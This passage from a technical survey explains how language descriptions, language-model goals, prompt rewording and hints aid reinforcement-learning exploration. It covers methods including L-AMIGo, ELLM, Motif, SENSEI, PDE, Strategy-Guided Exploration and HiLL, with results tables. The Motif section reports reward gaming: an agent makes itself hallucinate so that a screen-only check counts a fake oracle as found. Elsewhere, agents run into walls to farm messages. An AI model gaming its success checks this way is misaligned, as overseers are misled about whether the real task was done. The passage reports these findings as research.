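If the policy network gives the red door 0.6 and the yellow door 0.4, and the grounding network gives them 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.03 and 0.36, so the teacher proposes the yellow door 92% of the time.

The grounding network learns from the student's episodes to predict, from the starting state, the first description the student reached. It treats all other known descriptions as wrong answers, though many of them are achievable too, so the training data is noisy. The network made training more stable in a grid world where door colours changed between episodes. It made no clear difference in a second set of games, where the available goals changed less.

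In one grid-world task, the student has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The teacher proposed subgoals in an order that nobody had programmed: first opening any door, then opening doors of particular colours, then picking up the key, and finally picking up the ball.

### Results on 13 tasks

The 13 sparse-reward tasks came from the grid world MiniGrid and from MiniHack, a set of small challenges based on the dungeon game NetHack. The environments supplied the descriptions, which were always true but mostly useless. MiniGrid had 652 possible messages, of which an agent needed only 6 to 12 to complete a task. Useless messages in MiniHack included "that is a silly thing to zap".

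The table shows the final reward, averaged over the middle half of the runs to reduce the effect of outliers. A perfect score is about 1. In the key task, the agent fetches the ball from the locked room. In the wand task, it must find a magic wand and use it to kill a minotaur.

| Task | NovelD | L-NovelD | AMIGo | L-AMIGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, small map | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Key, medium map | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
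| Key, large map | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Wand, medium difficulty | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wand, hard | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| All 13 tasks | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

Language improved the overall score by 85% for NovelD and 47% for AMIGo. The gains were generally larger in larger environments. A bigger map has many more states but roughly the same messages, so the number of descriptions to explore hardly grows. But on the largest key map, AMIGo did about as well as its language version, L-AMIGo.

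Mu and colleagues also tried giving a fixed reward for every message, but agents trained this way did worse than agents with no bonus. In MiniHack, the rewarded agents kept running into the nearest wall because this produced a message. A designer who rewards descriptions therefore also needs some measure of novelty or difficulty.

The baselines were much stronger than in most earlier work on language rewards, but the MiniGrid comparison had a weakness because the agents without language never received the messages. When the researchers gave every agent the messages as input, the overall gains shrank to 46% for NovelD and 23% for AMIGo. On MiniGrid alone, AMIGo then scored 0.88 and L-AMIGo 0.90, although L-AMIGo still learned faster or more reliably on several tasks. Some of the original gain therefore came from extra information, which a designer could also use by adding the text to the policy's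 input.

### Captions in 3D worlds

*Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations* (Tam, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to simulated 3D worlds. One of its methods builds on Never Give Up, which stores an embedding of each state the agent visits during an episode. The exploration bonus is larger when the current embedding is far from its nearest neighbours in this memory.

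The researchers changed only what the embeddings represent. In one version, the simulator generates a caption of the scene and a pretrained text encoder embeds it. In the other, a pretrained image encoder, such as CLIP's, embeds the camera image directly, so the environment doesn't need to provide captions. CLIP learned from captioned images, so images with similar descriptions tend to get similar embeddings. Both versions use the embeddings only to calculate the bonus during training and never give them to the policy.

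Tam and colleagues measured exploration in a simulated city where the agent had no other task. They divided the map into 1,024 squares, some unreachable, and counted how many the agent visited in an episode.

| What the bonus was based on | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| No bonus, random actions | 60 |
| Image features learned during training | 83 |
| Features from an image classifier | 111 |
| Image features pretrained on captions | 153–162 |
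| The simulator's captions | 225–241 |
| The agent's exact coordinates | 346 |
| The square the agent was in | 539 |

The captions nearly tripled the area covered, and the image features pretrained on captions nearly doubled it. But a bonus based on the agent's position increased it even more. If the designer knows which property of the state matters and can measure it, a direct measurement may be better than a description. Captions are more useful when the designer doesn't know what will matter.

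The other world was a house full of toys and furniture. Versions with pretrained embeddings improved sample efficiency by 50 to 70% on tasks like lifting an object or putting it on a bed, and by 18 to 38% on searching several rooms for a toy. Here the image features did about as well as the captions. Features from an ordinary image classifier helped with lifting and placing objects but hurt performance on the search task, where the scenes contained many objects.

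The researchers also compared captions with randomised versions that grouped the images differently. A later section, on whether agents need to understand the words, covers this control and a similar one for L-AMIGo and L-NovelD.

### Combining known phrases into new goals

L-AMIGo's teacher can only propose descriptions of states the student has already reached. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) introduced IMAGINE, an agent that makes up new goals by recombining phrases it knows. It learns these phrases from a simulated partner that describes what the agent has done.

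If the coffee robot had learned "put the cup on the table" and "put the spoon in the sink", for example, it could set itself the goal "put the cup in the sink". To practise this, it must tell when it has succeeded, even though nobody has described that outcome to it. IMAGINE therefore learns a reward function alongside its policy, and builds both from separate modules so that they can generalise to new combinations of words.

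Recombination can also produce nonsensical goals like "pour the table". Mu and colleagues point out that IMAGINE needs a space of goals in which words combine perfectly. This suits an artificial world with a simple grammar better than a game like NetHack, whose messages are irregular and often irrelevant. IMAGINE explores so that it can follow new instructions later, while L-AMIGo explores to find the reward for one task.

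### ELLM: goals from a language model

A pretrained language model can suggest sensible goals that neither the designer nor the agent has come up with. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used this to train agents before giving them a task. Their method, ELLM, works as follows:

1. A program describes the agent's situation in words, such as which objects are nearby.
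2. A language model suggests several goals, and the software removes any the agent has already achieved in this episode.
3. The agent acts, and the program describes what it did.
4. A text encoder compares this description with each suggested goal. If the highest cosine similarity is above a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward.

This is the same similarity measure as in the previous section, but it compares two texts instead of an image and a text. The program that writes the descriptions does the harder job of recognising what happened.

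The researchers tested ELLM in Crafter, the survival game with 22 achievements, with Codex as the language model. They gave the agent many useless actions, such as trying to eat a zombie, so that common sense would matter more. They also made the game a little easier by strengthening the agent's attacks and reducing the wood needed for a table.

With no reward from the game, ELLM agents learned to unlock about six achievements per episode. Random network distillation and the other novelty-based methods all stayed below three. An agent with a perfect list of sensible goals reached about nine. One of the weaker baselines accurately detected when goals were achieved but rewarded absurd and useful goals equally. ELLM outperformed this baseline, which is good evidence that the language model's choice of goals helped.

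About 65% of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable. Another 14% didn't fit the agent's situation, 16% went against common sense, and 5% were impossible in the game, such as building a house. Among the goals the agent was rewarded for, 32% went against common sense. Agents can thus benefit from a fairly unreliable source of goals, at least when most of its suggestions are good.

ELLM was harder to use for learning a particular task afterwards. In Crafter, continuing to train the same agent worked poorly for every method. Du and colleagues instead trained a new agent and let the old one choose half of the new agent's exploratory moves. ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks they tried. Its best version also received the sequence of subgoals needed for each task, which partly explains its lead.

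In the second test, a simulated robot had to tidy a room by moving five misplaced objects. The robot used low-level actions such as turning and moving forward, and a language model answered yes or no to whether each object belonged in each place. ELLM had higher success rates than the baselines during pretraining in three of four rooms. It did best in the two rooms where the model correctly identified 86% and 88% of the correct places, compared with only 50% and 67% in the other two. Some of the model's answers counted as errors but were reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

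### Motif: preferences about game messages

ELLM queries the language model about the agent's current situation throughout training. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead made all the queries before training the agent. They used NetHack, in which a player explores a large dungeon that changes with every game. Between 10 and 20% of the game's screens come with a short message, such as "The door opens."

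The researchers first collected messages from agents trained to maximise the game score. They then showed 500,000 pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which message suggested better progress. A small network learned to give each message a score *r* that fits these answers, using the formula

*P*(message *a* preferred to *b*) = e^*r*(*a*) / ( e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*) )

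A difference of 2 between two scores therefore means an 88% chance that the model prefers the higher one. When a new agent trains, it receives

*r*(message) / *n*³

where *n* is how often the message has appeared in the episode. Scores below the median earn nothing. If the first "The door opens" is worth 1, the second is worth 1/8 and the third 1/27. Even if the agent opened doors forever, it would earn only about 1.2 in total.

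The highest-scoring messages included "You descend the stairs" and "You find a hidden passage", while "You kick the kitten" was among the lowest. Opening a door scores well because doors often lead somewhere useful, so the agent gets a reward before it discovers what is on the other side, whereas a novelty bonus can reward the door only for being unfamiliar.

An agent trained only on these rewards scored higher in the game than an agent trained directly on the score. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards did better still. The first result needs qualifying because the messages came from agents trained on the score, and the prompt told Llama 2 to value killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs. When Klissarov and colleagues removed this advice, the agent still did well, but not as well.

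Motif made significant progress on two tasks that rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. PPO never succeeded on either task, with or without a novelty bonus from random network distillation. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than PPO with the novelty bonus but had a lower final success rate.

The hardest task was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Motif recorded a success rate of about 30%, while no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which made it hallucinate, so another monster could look like the oracle. The software checked only what appeared on the screen, so it counted this as finding the oracle.

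Agents trained on the task reward alone never discovered this trick. Llama 2's preferences helped the agent survive long enough to find it, and the faulty task reward then reinforced it. When the researchers required the agent to be sober, Motif still succeeded, but less often. A slightly reworded prompt also led the agent to go down and look for the real oracle. A designer who checked only the success rate would have missed all this.

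Prompts could also be used to steer the agent's behaviour. When Llama 2 was asked to prefer gold, the agent collected 106% more of it than with a neutral prompt, and when Llama 2 was asked to prefer combat, the agent made 150% more kills. A prompt that favoured going down the dungeon had a smaller effect of 17%.

### SENSEI: comparing images and exploring from the interesting ones

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) adapts Motif to environments without messages. It shows GPT-4 pairs of images from an agent's earlier exploration and asks which image in each pair is more interesting. A network learns a score from the answers, as in Motif.

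The agent also learns a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action. Several networks make this prediction separately, and the agent gets a bonus where they disagree, since disagreement suggests that it hasn't learned that part of the world yet. The total reward is

*r*_interest + β × *r*_disagreement

with a larger β when the interest score is high. The agent first heads for an interesting state, such as standing next to a key, and then tries unfamiliar actions there, such as picking it up.

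The agent needs both the interest reward and the disagreement bonus. In a MiniHack task where the agent must fetch a key and open a chest, an agent trained only on interest often reached the chest with the key and then stayed near it, because GPT-4 rated this situation as interesting and opening the chest would have ended the episode. The disagreement bonus helped the agent get past this loitering problem.

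SENSEI completed both MiniHack tasks more often during exploration than Plan2Explore did, a method that uses only the disagreement bonus. On a simulated desk with drawers, buttons and blocks, it interacted with most objects more often than Plan2Explore or random network distillation did, with three runs per method. SENSEI worked about as well when GPT-4 wrote its own description of the desk from an image.

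Agents that started with SENSEI's world model also learned the MiniHack tasks faster. In one task, PPO needed over 20 million steps to succeed consistently, and Sancaktar and colleagues describe SENSEI as roughly 100 times faster. That figure can't include the 500,000 exploration steps that trained the world model, or the 500,000 that supplied images for GPT-4. Counting both would bring the advantage closer to 20 times. PPO is a weak baseline because it doesn't learn a world model, but SENSEI also beat DreamerV3, which does.

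### Asking the language model less often

Motif's queries don't slow down training, but the designer needs a varied collection of messages before training starts. In a new environment, gathering these messages may require an agent that can already explore well. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) solved this with ONI, a system in which a language model labels messages while the agent trains. The agent keeps training without waiting for the labels.

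In the simplest version of ONI, a language model labels each message as helpful or not, and the agent gets a reward whenever a message stored as helpful appears again. Another version trains a classifier on these labels so that similar messages can also earn rewards, and a third ranks pairs of messages, as Motif does. A language model with 8 billion parameters labelled about 810,000 messages during 2 billion steps, or about one for every 2,500 steps. Zheng and colleagues report that ONI matched Motif on several sparse-reward tasks in NetHack without needing a dataset collected in advance.

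Researchers were still using language models to set subgoals in 2026. In the Craftax system described earlier, a language model chooses the agent's training goals. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) stores a language model's subgoals and suggested actions in a memory, along with the agent's successful attempts. It queries the model again only when the memory hasn't helped for several episodes, and it discards low-confidence answers.

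MIRA doesn't change the reward. It gives each action a *utility* *U*, which is high when the action resembles a stored attempt at a relevant subgoal, and adds this to the advantage *A*:

new advantage = η × *A* + ξ × *U*

During training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, so the language model's influence fades. Until then, the policy can change even if the agent has never succeeded and every advantage is zero.

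Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that these updates don't vanish, but the updates could still go in the wrong direction. If the stored subgoals are wrong, their influence may fade before the agent finds any reward. In the paper's experiments, MIRA learned faster than standard reinforcement learning and did about as well as methods that query a language model much more often.

### When the descriptions or goals don't fit

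All of these methods need a way to recognise the agent's situation, and most of the experiments took that information from the game or simulator. Du and colleagues tested a more realistic alternative in Crafter by training a captioning model on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. The model rarely missed an achievement, but it often led to rewards for things the agent hadn't done. ELLM's performance dropped but remained fairly good. The test was still easier than a real environment, because the software used the captions only when the game reported that an action had succeeded.

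Image-based methods have similar trouble when the camera's view doesn't include what matters for the task. SENSEI's scores got worse when the robot's arm hid objects, so the researchers gave GPT-4 a second camera angle. To check whether "the tank is full", the coffee robot might need a sensor inside the tank.

Even with perfect descriptions, the goals a language model suggests may not suit the environment. Codex never suggested making Crafter's wooden pickaxe, which half of the achievements depend on. ELLM gives no reward for goals that the model doesn't suggest, so the agent could learn this step only by accident. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty bonus or telling the model what the agent has already achieved.

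A language model can reward goals that the agent can't reach. In NetHack, Llama 2 favoured interacting with armour and weapons, which is useful for a human player, but the agent had no actions for using them. Without a rule that reduced rewards for repeated messages, the agent got stuck in endless loops trying to use them.

L-AMIGo is also limited because the student must reach the exact description the teacher proposed. In MiniHack, Mu and colleagues replaced numbers and names with standard terms and allowed at most 100 different messages per task. The full game has far more messages, and many mean nearly the same thing. A student asked to "approach the door" would get no reward if the game reported that it had "arrived at the door".

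## Rewording the task so that a pretrained policy tries something else

The subgoal methods change what an agent gets rewarded for. A vision-language-action model has already learned to link instructions to movements during pretraining, so the designer can reword the instruction and see different behaviour on the next attempt, without changing the reward or the policy's weights.

### Why noise repeats the same mistake

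Suppose a robot's hand reaches for an object in 100 small steps, and noise shifts it 1 millimetre left or right at each step. The shifts mostly cancel out, so the hand typically ends up about √100 × 1 = 10 millimetres from where it would have gone, compared with 100 millimetres if every shift went the same way. The policy can also correct some of this drift as it observes the scene. This is why action noise didn't stop the robot in the earlier example from reaching for the kettle.

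An instruction affects every step of an attempt in a consistent way. Jiang and colleagues show this in a simulated kitchen, using a weak version of the vision-language-action model π0.5 that had learned from a small number of demonstrations of other tasks. Given the instruction "close the microwave", the arm grasped a mug, moved it towards the microwave and stalled. One of the training tasks was to put a similar mug in the microwave and close it, so the scene and the word "microwave" probably triggered the wrong movement. With noise added, the arm still reached for the mug in most attempts. With the instruction "push on the microwave door until it shuts", the same policy pushed the door closed.

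Keeping the same change throughout an attempt doesn't guarantee better results. Jiang and colleagues also tested *parameter noise*, which adds random numbers to the policy's weights at the start of each attempt and keeps them until the end. After training on 120 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 58.2%, about the same as the 58.4% for action noise. With ten times as much parameter noise, it was 6.8%. Most random changes to the weights don't correspond to any sensible plan, but a new sentence is more likely to correspond to one because the policy learned to act on sentences.

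This only works if the policy responds to the wording, and a later section covers robot policies that ignore their instructions.

### Searching for prompts that work

Jiang and colleagues call their method Prompt Driven Exploration (PDE). It first searches for useful prompts while the policy's weights stay frozen:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a vision-language model receives videos of the attempts.
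2. The model summarises in one sentence what the robot did under each prompt and where it failed. It then proposes five new prompts.
3. The robot makes ten attempts with each new prompt, which stays the same for the whole attempt.
4. The system keeps every prompt that led to at least one success. It also records the failed prompts with their summaries, so that the model can take them into account in the next round.

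The search runs for ten rounds. The videos matter because a weak policy may fail with every prompt at first, which would make all the rewards zero. A video can still show that the robot went for the mug instead of the door.

Jiang and colleagues compare this with *posterior sampling*, an older method that keeps a probability distribution over possible policies, draws one for each episode and updates the distribution from the result. Keeping such a distribution is impractical for a network with billions of weights. In PDE, each prompt makes the same network behave like a different policy, so the system can draw a prompt instead of a policy.

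In the microwave task, three separate searches each found, within 84 attempts, 9 to 12 prompts that worked at least once. Some, such as "swing the microwave door shut", described the movement. Others, such as "close the black appliance door on the left", avoided the misleading word.

A useful prompt doesn't have to describe the task accurately. On a real robot, one of the better prompts was "open the top drawer and put the tape above inside". The sentence makes little sense, but the added word "above" led the arm to move higher and avoid a collision. Jiang and colleagues report on their project page that this raised the success rate from about 15% to 45% without changing the policy's weights.

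Rewording the task can only bring out skills the policy already has, so it cannot make the coffee robot press a button if the robot never learned how. Even with the best prompts, the policy succeeded at the microwave task less than 40% of the time, so it still needed practice.

### Returning to the original wording

A person who uses the robot will say "close the microwave". This standard wording is the *canonical prompt*, and it is the one that counts when researchers evaluate the trained policy. During reinforcement learning, PDE therefore uses the canonical prompt for a share α of the attempts and picks at random from the discovered prompts for the rest. The share is

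α = *s* / 0.5, limited to the range from 0.05 to 1

where *s* is a running average of the success rate under the canonical prompt. If the robot succeeds 20% of the time with that prompt, α is 0.4. Once it succeeds half the time, every attempt uses the canonical prompt.

Practice under one prompt doesn't necessarily improve behaviour under another, so PDE also changes the PPO update. PPO normally divides an action's new probability by its old one. PDE replaces the new probability with the geometric mean of two probabilities:

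*r* = √( π(*a* | *p*) × π(*a* | *p*_c) ) / π_old(*a* | *p*)

Here *p* is the prompt the robot used in the attempt, *p*_c is the canonical prompt, and π(*a* | *p*) is the probability of action *a* under prompt *p* in the current situation.

Suppose the probability of pushing the door is 0.4 under the discovered prompt and 0.1 under the canonical one. At the start of the update, *r* is √(0.4 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.5. If the push led to success, PPO adjusts the policy to increase *r*, which it can do by making the push more likely under either prompt. The robot therefore becomes more likely to push the door when the instruction is "close the microwave", even though it made the successful push under different wording.

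The method learns less from failures than standard PPO does. In standard PPO, *r* starts at 1, and clipping stops PPO from making a bad action any less likely once *r* falls below 0.8. Here *r* starts at 0.5, so a bad action with these probabilities doesn't change the weights.

Jiang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on ten altered tasks. The success rate during training was 59.6% when updates used both prompts, 49.6% with only the canonical prompt and 45.0% with only the prompt from the attempt. Practising with only the best prompt raised the training success rate to 65.4%, but that policy succeeded only 39.6% of the time under the canonical prompt, compared with 63.8% for the full method.

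In the microwave task, PDE raised the success rate under the canonical prompt from zero to nearly 100% in 100 training steps, while training with action noise reached about 10%. The PDE policy also succeeded 95% of the time with five wordings it hadn't been trained on.

### Results on 120 altered tasks

The main test used LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the objects, positions or goals in simulated robot tasks. A task counted as hard if the policy's initial success rate was below 10%, and as easy if it was at least 80%. The table shows success rates under the canonical prompt.

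| Training method | Hard | Medium | Easy | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.3% | 45.1% | 94.3% | 43.5% |
| PPO with action noise | 13.3% | 78.2% | 96.0% | 58.4% |
| PPO with learned noise | 17.2% | 81.1% | 95.4% | 60.6% |
| PPO with PDE | 19.5% | 85.2% | 97.5% | 63.3% |

PDE did best in every group, but a better form of noise achieved almost two thirds of PDE's gain over action noise on the hard tasks. In that version, a network learned how much noise to add, and the agent received a bonus for keeping its actions varied. The success rates on hard tasks have standard errors of about five percentage points, so the difference between 17.2% and 19.5% could be due to chance.

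The averages also don't show how many tasks stayed unsolved. With a different robot model, GR00T, 49 tasks started with no successes. PDE reached some success on 11 of them and action noise on nine, including five that only PDE solved and three that only action noise solved. Both methods failed on the other 35. If PDE could find everything that noise finds and more, it should also have solved those three, so some of the difference between the methods is probably luck.

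The search for prompts added few simulation steps to training. Jiang and colleagues report 60,000 steps for each set of ten tasks, compared with 15 million for the rest of training. Their settings allow up to 5,000 attempts in the search, which would leave only 12 steps for each. The search may therefore have ended early on many tasks, or a "step" may contain several motor commands. Even if the search took ten times as many steps as reported, it would add only 4% to the rest of training.

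### Three ways in which prompts changed learning

Jiang and colleagues chose three tasks that show different patterns. The table gives success rates during training, where step 0 is before any change to the policy's weights.

| Task and method | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, action noise | 0% | 65.2% | 93.5% |
| First task, PDE | 24.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Second task, action noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
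| Second task, PDE | 4.3% | 29.5% | 77.7% |
| Third task, action noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Third task, PDE | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |

On the first task, prompts made learning faster, but noise would have been enough. On the second, the prompts produced the few early successes that PPO needed to start learning. A novelty bonus and Robometer's progress rewards stayed at zero on this task.

The third pattern is harder to explain, because PDE hadn't succeeded by step 30 either. The policy trained on several tasks at once, so skills from the others may have carried over. Or it may have found its first success by chance later. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

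Parameter noise did surprisingly well at first, with 33.3% success on the second task and 47.1% on the third at step 0, but it fell to zero on both by step 120. The agent could therefore earn reward without new prompts, but training failed to turn those early successes into a reliable policy.

### ManiSkill and a real robot

In another test, a robot in the ManiSkill simulator had to put objects on a plate despite changes such as new backgrounds, unfamiliar objects and different starting positions. The overall success rate was 37.6% before reinforcement learning, 62.3% after training with action noise and 73.3% after training with PDE.

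Jiang and colleagues designed PDE mainly for policies that rarely succeed, but here it helped least on the hardest tasks, where it beat action noise by 7 percentage points, compared with about 13 on medium and easy tasks. Action noise already reached 52% on the hard tasks, so lack of reward wasn't the main obstacle. New prompts can apparently also help a policy that already earns some reward.

On a real robot arm, the researchers trained π0.5 with 40 demonstrations of each of ten tasks. They then applied reinforcement learning to three tasks, with 128 practice attempts per task, and tested the resulting policy 20 times on each.

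| Task | Before | Action noise | PDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container on the bottom rack | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| Tape in the top drawer | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Container in the bowl | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Average | 15% | 20% | 45% |

In total, PDE succeeded in 27 of 60 tests and action noise in 12, a difference unlikely to come from chance in the tests alone. The 128 attempts correspond to two rounds of PPO with 64 attempts each, so they probably don't include any attempts the robot made during the search for prompts.

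### Would any paraphrase do?

PDE might work simply because varied wording produces varied behaviour. To test this, Jiang and colleagues had a vision-language model write five paraphrases of each instruction without seeing any attempts. The rest of the training stayed the same.

These paraphrases did about as well as action noise according to the paper's main text, and somewhat better according to its appendix. They did worse than PDE. Before reinforcement learning, the paraphrases had an average success rate of 6.8%, compared with 29.2% for the prompts PDE found. On nine of the ten tasks, none of the paraphrases ever worked.

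This is good evidence that the choice of prompt matters, but it doesn't show that the model's diagnosis of the videos does, because PDE also tried up to 50 prompts per task and kept only those that worked. A fairer test would have the model write 50 paraphrases without seeing the videos and keep the successful ones. If that did as well as PDE, the videos would be unnecessary.

Jiang and colleagues also tried PDE on language models. In a programming test, the model itself rewrote the problem statements after looking at its own attempts. After the first batch of training, it solved 42.4% of new problems, compared with 29.9% for standard reinforcement learning. Standard training caught up by about the eighth batch and finished ahead. On 30 competition mathematics problems, PDE scored 48.9% after the first round, compared with 45.8% for standard training, but both ended at 53.3%. These models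 could already solve many of the problems, so standard training had plenty of reward to learn from. A later section covers hints for problems that a model never solves.

### Strategy-Guided Exploration: writing a plan before acting

A language-model agent can also write the text that changes its behaviour. In one example from *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to save a note on a phone as a .txt file, which required opening a drop-down menu. As with the robot and the mug, ordinary random sampling didn't help, because it only made the agent tap slightly different points near the file name.

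In Strategy-Guided Exploration (SGE), the agent writes a short strategy before each action. In the phone example, different strategies led it to tap different parts of the screen, including the menu.

SGE chooses its strategy more randomly than its actions, so the agent tries unusual plans but carries them out predictably. A language model picks each word or word fragment at random from a list of possibilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks unlikely ones. In most tests, the temperature was 1.2 for the strategy and 0.7 for everything else. If one of two options has a 10% chance at a temperature of 1, its chance is about 14% at 1.2 and 4% at 0.7.

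The agent also learns from its earlier strategies during training. In a quarter of cases, the prompt includes a strategy that failed on the same task, usually with an instruction to criticise it and write a better one. In some other cases, the prompt includes a successful strategy as inspiration. The trained agent doesn't need these examples during evaluation.

The comparison method was GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that makes several attempts at each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, it has nothing to reinforce. SGE uses the same algorithm but changes how the agent produces its attempts.

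On 606 hard programming problems, the original model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 tries. A method that only makes existing successes more reliable can't get past 69%. After training, the best baseline reached 64% per attempt and SGE reached 73%. SGE must therefore have learned to solve some problems that the original model failed in all 2,048 tries.

The table shows success rates on new tasks, averaged over three training runs.

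| Test | Before training | GRPO | SGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Simulated household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through code | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The GRPO agents also wrote strategies, so the gain came from SGE's extra randomness and use of earlier strategies. In a separate test, asking for a strategy made little difference by itself. Raising the temperature for only the strategy worked better than raising it for the whole response. Failed strategies were more useful as examples than successful ones. In the programming test, the examples could also include error messages from failed programs. GRPO didn't carry these messages over from one attempt to the next, so some of SGE's lead there may come from the additional feedback.

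SGE improved models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but hardly helped one with 600 million, which stayed close to zero on the hardest problems. Szot and colleagues conclude that the model must already be able to come up with different strategies and follow them. Rewording has the same limit in PDE, where it can't give a robot a new skill.

### Using a language model's plan with an untrained policy

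An untrained robot policy can't follow a reworded instruction, but a language model can still influence what the policy tries. *ExploRLLM* (Ma, Luijkx and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 write programs that choose actions for a robot arm. During training, one of these programs controlled a set share of the steps, and the policy controlled the rest. The algorithm could learn from both sets of actions, unlike PPO, which needs actions from the current policy.

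In a task where the arm had to put a letter in a bowl, the success rate was 86% when the program controlled 20% of the steps and 56% when it controlled none. The program alone reached 60%. On a longer task with several letters, the policy learned only with the program's help. When the program controlled more than half the steps, training became unstable, partly because the policy got less practice. The agents received rewards for partial progress, so Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the program could help them learn from a purely sparse reward.

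Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LLM-TALE, which lets the robot find out which of several plans works. GPT-4o lists the steps of a task and different ways to do each one, such as picking up a box from the top or the side. A simple controller moves the hand in a straight line towards the chosen target, and the policy learns to correct this movement. The robot chooses option *i* with a probability proportional to

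e^(β*V*ᵢ) × *c*ᵢ

where *V*ᵢ is the return the software predicts for that option and β controls how strongly the prediction counts. The factor *c*ᵢ shrinks each time the robot chooses the option. If two options have the same predicted return but one has a factor of 1 and the other 0.5, the robot picks the less-tried option twice as often.

In simulation, the robot had to put a box in a cupboard without tilting it. After about 50,000 steps, it had learned that picking the box up from the side worked best. Transferred to a real robot, the policy succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. GPT-4o's plan without the learned corrections failed all 15 times because the robot hit the cupboard.

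Luijkx and colleagues used software that turned each part of the plan into a target for the hand, so their policy didn't need to understand language. The method requires the exact positions of the objects, and so far it works only with simple shapes such as cubes, boxes and drawer handles.

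## Giving hints to language models that never earn a reward

A language model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning can fail to earn any reward, just like a robot that never closes the microwave. The model writes a solution to a problem, and a program compares its final answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This setup is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model is the policy, each word or word fragment is an action, and a whole solution is an episode.

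Researchers have tried adding hints to problems that a model never solves on its own, so that it sometimes succeeds. But after training, the model has to solve problems without the hints.

### Why eight wrong answers teach nothing

Most of this work builds on GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, the baseline for Strategy-Guided Exploration. Where PPO trains a network to predict rewards, GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. The advantage of answer *i* is

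*A*ᵢ = ( *r*ᵢ − *r̄* ) / ( *s* + ε )

where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every word in the answer gets this advantage.

If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. The same happens if all eight are right.

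If each answer has a probability *p* of being right, the chance that a group of *G* answers includes both right and wrong ones is

1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With *p* = 0.1% and eight answers per group, about 0.8% of groups are informative. A hint that raises *p* to 20% makes about 83% of groups informative. Reaching 83% without the hint would take nearly 1,800 answers per question. But a hint that nearly gives away the answer, raising *p* to 99%, makes only about 8% of groups informative.

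Groups without any signal are common in practice. *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) reports that, for models trained to recommend products, 55% and 63% of groups on two datasets gave no signal at the end of training. Revealing the beginning of the correct answer cut these shares to about 12% and 17%.

### HiLL: a second model that learns to write hints

A hint doesn't change how the program checks the answer. In SAGE, the method introduced in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model writes its own hints from a reference solution, with several levels of detail. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a separate model to write them. Their method, HiLL, works as follows:

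1. The model being trained, called the *reasoner*, answers each question eight times.
2. If all eight answers are wrong, a second model, the *hinter*, reads the question, one wrong answer and the reference solution, and writes four hints.
3. The reasoner answers the question eight more times with each hint.
4. The system scores the hints and uses the answers from the best one to train the reasoner. It trains the hinter on the scores of all four.

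The score is high when a hint leads to a mixture of right and wrong answers, and lower when the right answers depend heavily on the hint. Suppose the reasoner can't simplify an equation. The hint "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests a step it might have tried by itself. A hint that writes out the factors completes that step for it, so its right answers would depend more on the hint.

Xia and colleagues measure this dependence as *hint reliance*. For a solution τ to question *q* with hint *h*, it is

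ρ(τ) = log π(τ | *q* + *h*) − log π(τ | *q*)

where π is the probability that the reasoner writes that solution. If the hint makes the solution ten times as likely, ρ is log 10 ≈ 2.3. Averaging over the correct solutions gives ρ_c, and the researchers prove that

*p* ≥ *p*_h × e^(−ρ_c)

where *p*_h and *p* are the chances of success with and without the hint. With *p*_h = 20% and ρ_c = 2.3, the reasoner must succeed at least 2% of the time without the hint.

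This describes the reasoner before the update, so it doesn't predict how much training will help. It also implies that a very effective hint can't have low reliance. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 20%, ρ_c must be at least log 200 ≈ 5.3. In practice, HiLL divides the reliance by the solution's length and multiplies the hint's score by e^(−ρ/0.3) when the result is positive.

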